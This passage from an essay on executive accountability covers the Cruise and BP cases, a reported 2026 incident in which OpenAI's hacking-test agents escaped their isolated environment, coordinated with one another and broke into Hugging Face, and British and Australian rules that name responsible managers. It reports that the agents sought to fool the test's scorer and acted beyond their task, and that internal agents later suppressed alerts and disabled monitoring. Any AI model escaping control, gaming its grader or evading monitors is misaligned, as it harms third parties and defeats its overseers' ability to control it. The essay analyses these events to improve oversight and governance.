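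Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other senior people in December. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators in a report published in January 2024. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive regulators. It concluded that staff had expected the video to show what had happened, but that a bad internet connection had interrupted it. Later that year Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

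The departures came before the explanation, although the board presumably knew some of what the lawyers were finding. Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, and none of those who attended made sure regulators knew too. This suggests that the attitude was widespread and that someone else in the room would often have done the same. Vogt had led the company for much of its existence and had more influence over that attitude than anyone else, so this is one of the better cases for replacing a leader.

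Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had let one of them drag a pedestrian, a problem that replacing Vogt, its chief executive, could not solve. It also appointed a chief safety officer and resumed driving with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, too soon for anyone to tell whether the new leaders had made it safer.

### What people at OpenAI knew

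In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

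People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong well before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability in OpenAI–Hugging Face*, pieced together the sequence from the company's own reports:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
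| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Made partial repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert, after the attack on Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

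Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues count 64 days from the first sign to 29 July, the day they say OpenAI "finally pulled the plug", when staff found a last copy of a research model still running. OpenAI had begun stopping the tests ten days earlier, so 54 days would be fairer. Even during those 54 days, staff twice decided to carry on after a security alert.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary published the same day, it wrote that the signals "should have" triggered one. OpenAI admitted only in the summary that its response fell short of what the company ought to expect.

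It is harder to say who was responsible for that response. On-call staff made the decision in June. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. If so, those leaders resumed testing without knowing something that others in the company knew. Something similar happened at BP, where staff merged safety reports until the deaths at Texas City were no longer mentioned. In both companies, senior people decided how staff should pass on warnings.

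Months before the attack, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra precautions followed. In response to the investigation, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

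This exchange is the closest thing on record to an identifiable decision by executives. The employees warned beforehand about monitoring, which later failed. It still matters how many other warnings those executives were getting and exactly what the emails asked for. A Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that, according to employees, president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. That does not show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

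### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no executives. It also lists "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets California add people or companies later.

The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It calls the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned for nearly a decade about cyberattacks using AI and had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. The complaint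 also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint is strongest where it describes a decision that somebody made. Documents can show whether OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and whether it followed its own testing policies. A claim about culture is much vaguer and harder to prove, since a lawyer could find people in a hurry at almost any technology company.

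Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the escape is also a harder question than the complaint suggests. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. But a company can expect agents to try to escape without knowing which flaw will let them out, and by July OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants,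 the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each person the company misled. Any changes the court orders may matter more than the penalties because they could bind OpenAI even if its leaders changed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

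### What METR was asked to investigate

One of those reports came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In many cases, the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned task.

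These findings concern the agents. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover how the company had handled the earlier incidents during training, how it investigated the attack or what it planned to fix. Like the Baker panel at BP, METR could do careful work without examining who at the company had decided what.

METR discloses that it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though METR says nothing else of importance was removed without a note in the text. METR also writes that its dependence on good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in, influenced some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. METR's silence about executives does not clear them, although there is no sign that it left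 out anything damaging to them.

### Whether other leaders would have done the same

Pusateri's reply in effect applies the substitution test to OpenAI's leaders, and some evidence favors OpenAI. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Chinese summary adds Google. If several companies with different leaders had similar incidents, replacing OpenAI's leaders might not have prevented this one.

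But OpenAI could have done better. It already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs, and somebody could have decided to use it for these tests too, but it was not used. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available at the time might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

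The other companies' incidents are also little help in judging OpenAI's decision in early July about whether to resume a test after agents had taken over an internal service. To apply the substitution test properly, an investigator would need to know what Anthropic, Meta and Google did when they first noticed something wrong. If their staff stopped the tests and OpenAI's did not, the comparison would count against OpenAI.

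After reading about the employees' warnings, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that a "greedy company" had made a bad choice, that its management "should be replaced", and that the board should be liable if it did nothing. In calling the company greedy, Marcus was guessing at its motive. The executives reportedly mentioned a release date in their reply, and any successor would also have release dates and competitors. A better argument for replacing them would be that they had the authority to delay the tests, received a specific warning and carried on. Even then, the board would need to tell the successor what to do differently the next time an employee asks for more monitoring.

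### What changed at OpenAI

Most of the changes OpenAI announced in August were procedural. It paused part of the training of the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It required monitoring of written reasoning when it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. It also clarified when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

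If those rules had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would probably have had to stop the test, or at least find someone with the authority to let it continue. The changes address a real weakness and do not depend on who is on duty, but they did not solve the problem immediately. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

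OpenAI also dismissed three safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on investigating the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members involved*, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when Wang asked.

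Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but that assumes the three were dismissed for raising concerns. OpenAI disputes this, and the question is unsettled. The effect on other staff may not depend on who is right. The three wrote in a public letter that current employees were afraid to speak up, which is the kind of fear Dekker warns about. The three have an interest in saying so, and there is no count of concerns reported before and after the dismissals.

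### Suing the chief executive

Florida took a different approach, suing Altman as well as OpenAI over the alleged harms of ChatGPT. It filed the lawsuit on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front on* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding the risks of addiction, self-harm and violence. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over claims the technology is* (2026).

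These are also allegations. When at least eight other states brought similar lawsuits in October, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Tech Times considers it unusual to name a chief executive personally and expects the claim to face real obstacles.

Florida's suit still has an advantage over a complaint about culture, because a court can examine what one person knew and decided. If the state can show that a warning reached Altman and that he had the authority to act on it but did not, it will have identified a fault that no statement about the company could capture. Proof only that he was in charge would establish that he has to answer for ChatGPT, which is a weaker basis for holding him liable.

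Altman's connection to the Hugging Face attack looks more distant, if the employees are right that other executives made most everyday security decisions. Alabama is investigating it anyway, and the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman for Massive* (2026) has Altman's name in the headline. Delegating security is not a fault in itself, but Altman had some control over whom to trust with it, what they had to report and how far release dates could limit their choices, and an inquiry could examine each.

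The most specific claim about Altman's own conduct comes from a different case, Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit. In testimony played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

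If Murati is right, local rationality and market pressure would do little to excuse Altman. Competition may explain why an executive wants to skip a review, but most competent executives under the same pressure would not misreport what the lawyers said, so under the substitution test the fault would lie with the individual. The review process would also have been weak, because the safety board relied on one executive's word about legal advice. A company could fix that by having the lawyers write to the board directly.

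However, Murati is only one witness, and both she and Musk run companies that compete with OpenAI. A mistaken statement is also not necessarily a lie, and Harrison Dupré's article includes no reply from Altman. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, then reinstated him within days after protests from staff and pressure from Microsoft. OpenAI responded to the doubts about his honesty with a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

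### The model as the bad apple

The AI models themselves were also blamed. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* appeared two days after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The word "rogue" fits the bad-apple theory because it implies that the testing was basically safe until an unreliable component failed. OpenAI also quarantined the research model mainly responsible for the attack, much as an airline suspends a pilot.

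The evidence favours a different explanation. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' usual limits for the test, and that the agents were not pursuing a goal of their own, because OpenAI had told them to hack. Its own investigation found several other conditions that made trouble more likely:

- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.
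- Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating in similar ways.
- With the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, models in a later test were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

The third finding is the most important. If a pilot is dangerous in one cockpit and safe in another, investigators have reason to examine the cockpit. OpenAI designed that test after the attack, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but the difference is too large to ignore.

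Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues conclude that what a model does is "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", and that investigators should start with management. Starting there is good advice, but the claim goes too far, because nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. The research model drove most of the intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, played a smaller part. Some agents that found the message board declined to join in. The models' behaviour therefore needs its own explanation, and METR's reconstruction of why agents took part resembles what Dekker asks investigators to do for a flight crew.

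Tracing the attack to the model's tendencies also implicates OpenAI, which trained the research model, chose what to reward, set the tasks and decided which safeguards to leave off. A pilot's flaws can seldom be traced to the airline in this way, because airlines hire adults whose characters are already formed. A defect in the model is partly a defect in how OpenAI made it, so the company cannot excuse the defect as bad luck.

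At a meeting with journalists in July, Brockman said the attack was indicative of "the moment that we're in" (Fortune, 2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest there is some truth in that. But describing the attack as a sign of the times, or as the work of a rogue model, leaves out the executives who told two employees that the tests could not wait.

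## Assigning responsibility inside AI companies in advance

Outsiders still cannot tell which OpenAI executive was supposed to make sure that somebody monitored the tests behind the attack on Hugging Face. A company can settle such questions in advance by writing down who is responsible for each risk, as British banks have done since 2016. If an accident follows, a regulator can ask what that person did to prevent it, and nobody has to argue about whether the person is a bad apple.

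### How Britain names responsible bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime. Before someone takes a senior post, the bank needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority. The bank submits a "statement of responsibilities" listing the parts of the bank the person will manage, and keeps a map of how it divides responsibilities among its managers.

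In May 2016 Parliament added a "duty of responsibility". According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), a regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves three things:

- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent or stop it.

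Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that rule before it took effect.

The FCA asks what a competent manager would have done at that time, in the same role and circumstances. This is close to the substitution test, and it protects managers from being judged in hindsight. The FCA also lists 18 other factors it may consider, including whether the manager questioned the information they received, sought independent expert advice and assessed the risks before restructuring the business. A manager may delegate a task but must choose someone capable and keep checking on them.

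BP's executives might have struggled to meet this standard. They cut spending without assessing the effect on safety, and John Browne received a report that left out three deaths at Texas City. A regulator would have asked whether, after the Grangemouth fire, a competent chief executive would have checked what staff had removed from such reports.

The FCA also expects departing managers to take reasonable steps towards an orderly handover. One respondent to its consultation objected that many senior managers leave on bad terms, but the FCA kept the requirement. A handover is important when a company dismisses its chief executive after a disaster, because the successor needs to know which warnings nobody has dealt with.

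Riskier businesses need tighter control from their managers. Under the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, a strategy of entering high-risk areas calls for strong control and monitoring. By the same reasoning, a company that trains models to hack needs closer oversight from senior managers than one that sells a customer-service chatbot.

The duty applies only if the bank has broken a rule, although separate conduct rules also require senior managers to keep their part of the business under effective control. AI companies have few rules to follow, compared with thousands for banks, so copying the duty into AI law would achieve little unless lawmakers also decided what the companies must do.

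### Few penalties and a lot of paperwork

The regulators have publicly penalised only a few senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a colleague. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. After TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using them. The authority found that Abarca had not made sure the bank properly checked whether its main IT supplier was ready. Both fines were for breaches of the conduct rules, not the duty of responsibility.

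The finding against Abarca is about a decision rather than his character, but there have been too few cases to judge the regime easily. There may be few because managers behave better when they know exactly what they answer for, or because regulators find it too hard to prove that someone's steps were unreasonable. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the effect on individual behaviour was positive. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinions don't measure misconduct.

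The complaints about paperwork are better documented. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses, largely from financial firms and trade associations. Many were about the staff below senior managers whom firms must certify every year as fit for their jobs. Large firms carried out thousands of these assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Others disliked having to update statements of responsibilities for temporary changes. Under FCA rules, for example, a senior manager's absence of more than 12 weeks counts as a significant change.

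The government and the regulators now want to halve the burden. The government plans to remove the certification requirement from statute and leave any replacement to the regulators. It would also let firms appoint some senior managers without advance approval and move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities into the regulators' rulebooks. Some respondents warned that responsibilities might become less clear, but most criticism was about the number of people and forms involved. Few respondents argued against making senior managers personally accountable. An AI regulator might therefore do better to name ten people at each company than a thousand.

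Several firms also told HM Treasury that personal accountability deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This could be a serious problem in AI, where companies compete for a small number of researchers and managers. It also suggests that candidates take the regime seriously, since people would be unlikely to turn down a job over a duty they expected nobody to enforce.

### Australia's duty on company officers

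In most of Australia, workplace safety law requires every officer of a company to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety duties. This requirement applies without anyone having to assign it. An officer is a director or anyone else who takes part in decisions that affect a substantial part of the business. Officers must understand the company's hazards, make sure it has the resources and procedures to control them, and make sure that information about incidents reaches people who respond in time. They must also verify that staff use those resources and procedures.

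An officer can break this duty even if nobody is hurt, and a court can convict an officer without having convicted the company. In principle this deals with the problem of luck, because a court could convict an executive who made a reckless cut even if no accident followed. But an inspector is much more likely to hear about a dangerous decision after somebody has died.

New Zealand has a similar law. At trial in 2024, a judge found Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, guilty of failing in this duty after a falling container killed a dock worker on a night shift. The judge criticised Gibson for not doing enough to make sure the company monitored how people really worked around its cranes, not for failing to supervise the docks in person. Dekker has long argued that practice drifts away from the written rules, and here a court held a chief executive responsible for finding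 out how far it had drifted.

### What AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing AI has to the British system. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation. They must assign people to oversee each risk, manage it, support and monitor that work, and check independently that the work is effective, and must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission can fine companies that break the law behind the code, but not their executives.

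California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The largest AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million from a company for each violation. Companies must also let certain staff report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a danger, though a quarterly report would have been too slow to help OpenAI in July.

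The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required companies to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, and its penalties also fall on companies.

| | Who has the duty? | Who can be punished? |
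|---|---|---|
| British banking rules | Senior managers, each for a stated area | The bank and the manager |
| Australian safety law | The company and all its officers | The company and the officer |
| EU code for AI | The company, which assigns responsibilities internally | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company |

### Who can stop a release

AI companies have given some people power over releases without any law requiring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Under its 2024 policy, this officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, who took the post that year, is also the company's chief science officer. Holding both posts probably gives him more influence than a separate safety officer would have, but it also gives him an interest in releasing better models.

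At OpenAI, a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils to review plans for dangerous models, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell who decides.

Power over releases may also come too late. The research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so a committee that met only before a launch could not have prevented the attack. Somebody also needs the authority to stop training and testing, so OpenAI's decision in August to clarify who can halt a test was useful.

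It is less clear who controls budgets than who controls releases, because none of the three companies has published a separate budget that its safety officer or committee controls. Recent events suggest that chief executives control budgets. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the months before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A safety officer who needed those people a year earlier could presumably have asked for them, but could not have reassigned them alone.

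These companies' published policies do not commit them to any particular penalty for a named person who neglects a risk. Bhardwaj argues in *Avoiding man-made disasters like Grenfell* that executives should lose money when safety failures kill people. BP reclaimed £1.8 million from a chief executive who had not disclosed relationships with colleagues, so Bhardwaj thinks companies could do the same after disasters. The comparison is fair, but such a penalty would miss executives who took bad risks and were lucky. Boards would deter more of them by withholding pay from anyone who ignored a serious warning, whether or not harm followed.

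A penalty after the event may also be useless if the harm is big enough, because taking back an executive's bonus would do little to compensate the victims. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

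### Whether competitors would go ahead anyway

An AI executive accused of moving too fast would probably reply that competitors would have gone ahead anyway. This goes further than saying a successor would have done the same, because it implies the danger would remain even if the company shut down.

Competition limits what executives can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between 12% and 23% of a six-to-12-month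 lead over a Chinese company.

People lower down in AI companies agree that one company cannot solve the problem alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They appealed to a government that could bind all the companies instead of asking their own employers to stop.

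Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, either. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) points out that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. An executive who thinks everyone should slow down may therefore be unable to arrange it.

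Competition is a much weaker excuse for how a company builds AI. Amodei himself writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' reasoning, and its competitors did not stop it from using that software in the tests that led to the attack. Competition may explain why the executives who received the employees' warnings were in a hurry, but they would still have to show that monitoring the tests would have delayed them too much.

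Recent delays suggest that companies can spare some time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused training in August. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse. It also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model in its first 14 days for research on improving later models.

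There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other, so each fell behind less than it would have by slowing alone. Second, outsiders cannot easily check how far a delay set a company back. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have been working on other parts of training at that stage anyway. Amodei says the delay was a deliberate choice to meet a higher standard, and that no incident prompted it.

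### The arithmetic of staying in the race

Another reader, who posts as RogerDearnaley, uses numbers to set out the argument for continuing. If executives think things have an 80% chance of going well when their own company moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, RogerDearnaley concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

This assumes that the company would win. If it has only an even chance of winning, staying in the race makes the chance of a good outcome 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%, which is still better than the 60% from dropping out. But a strong competitor also makes everyone else hurry. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten percentage points, whoever wins, the company would do better to leave.

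Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar objection without the numbers. Amodei defends keeping Anthropic near the front of AI development by saying that this can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also makes others race towards superintelligence, and that this isn't worth it if Anthropic's own safety practices are inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

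The 20-point gap is also an executive's own estimate of how much safer their company is than its rivals. The heads of several companies could each make the same estimate, but they can't all be right, and they have money and reputations at stake. An executive who relies on this argument should therefore be willing to let outsiders examine the estimate, including people who would prefer the company to stop.

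The calculation leaves out every option between racing and stopping. A company can stay in the race and still monitor its tests, wait two weeks before using a new model for research, or support a law that would slow everyone. So the argument might excuse an executive for building AI at all, but not for rejecting easy precautions.

### Executives who help to write the rules

Executives also influence how hard their companies have to compete. Amodei describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of a favourable effect, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a practice just to fit in. Even so, the method costs almost nothing, and any chief executive whose company has a good safety practice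 can use it.

Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and measures to pace the whole industry. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable for harm even if they complied with AI legislation. These proposals would make it easier for a careful executive to wait. But they put the duties on companies, and none of the five elements involves naming an officer accountable for a risk.

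Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. But, as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so a rival could endorse the proposal without changing anything.

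Executives' actions on actual bills are better evidence than their proposals. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group says it wants one national framework instead of a different law in each state. That position is reasonable, but an executive who works against a rule that would bind competitors has a weaker claim to be helpless against competition. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Rules that Anthropic favours might also benefit it commercially, since a large company can afford audits more easily than a new one.

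Companies can also write the excuse of competition into their policies in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A published condition is better than an excuse invented later, because outsiders can check whether the company met it. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless competitor can lower standards across the industry.

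### The statement against Anthropic

Some critics think competition is no excuse for Anthropic in particular. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving rules and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatories and that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion.

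The signatories concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. The race would go on if Anthropic closed, so reading the statement as blaming one bad company would repeat the bad-apple error with a company in place of a person. But the signatories single out Anthropic because they think it is unique in presenting itself as a safety company. Market pressure is a poor defence against that charge, because a rival's progress might force Anthropic to train models faster but cannot force it to exaggerate how safe they are.

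The statement is too short to settle the separate question of whether Anthropic has exaggerated. The change to its pledge is documented, but the claim about self-serving lobbying depends partly on motive. Some signatories run AI companies, and the group includes people who usually disagree about whether AI should speed up or slow down. A better test would compare what Anthropic told investors and the public about each risk with what its executives knew at the time.

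Public warnings help with such a test because they show what executives knew. The groups suing the five companies quote Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk on the possibility of catastrophe, but name only companies as defendants. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, and that every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own. An executive who read that would struggle to call a similar attack unforeseeable. However, if lawyers treat every warning as an admission, executives may stop giving them, and the public would know less about the danger.

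### Scapegoats with job titles

A company could make a safety officer responsible for things the officer cannot control, just as Dekker says companies do to operators. If the chief executive sets the release date and the budget, a named officer who can only advise will take the blame for the chief executive's decisions. A fine like Abarca's is fair only if the person fined could have done what the regulator expected. An AI company should therefore also name whoever sets release dates and budgets as responsible for the resulting risks.

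The British rules offer some protection against misleading job titles. The FCA does not have to accept a bank's map of responsibilities, and can use emails, minutes and recordings to find out who really did what. If the FCA lacked these powers, a company could give a junior manager an impressive title while other people made the decisions.

Dividing up risks creates another difficulty, because accidents often arise between departments. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that another team had seen. A chart with one owner for model behaviour and another for network security could have looked complete and still left nobody responsible for passing on that information. A chief executive should probably be responsible for any risk that falls between other people's roles, since nobody else has authority over every department.

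Named executives may also concentrate on proving that they took steps. Lawyers would advise them to commission reports, hold meetings and keep minutes, even if this makes nothing safer. The British complaints about certificates suggest this is likely. Regulators can reduce the problem by checking whether safety measures work, such as whether a monitoring system catches an agent that testers have told to misbehave.

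Independent evaluators inside the company could check this. Amodei compares evaluators who have much the same access as employees to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas an evaluator like METR depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

Reasonable steps are also harder to define in AI than in banking. Nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough for the most capable models, and if regulators judged each executive by what the others do, the whole industry could meet the standard and still be dangerous. Regulators could begin with easier cases. For example, an executive responsible for the risk from testing should be able to show what they did when an employee warned them about monitoring, who checked that this response worked, and why they let the tests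 continue.
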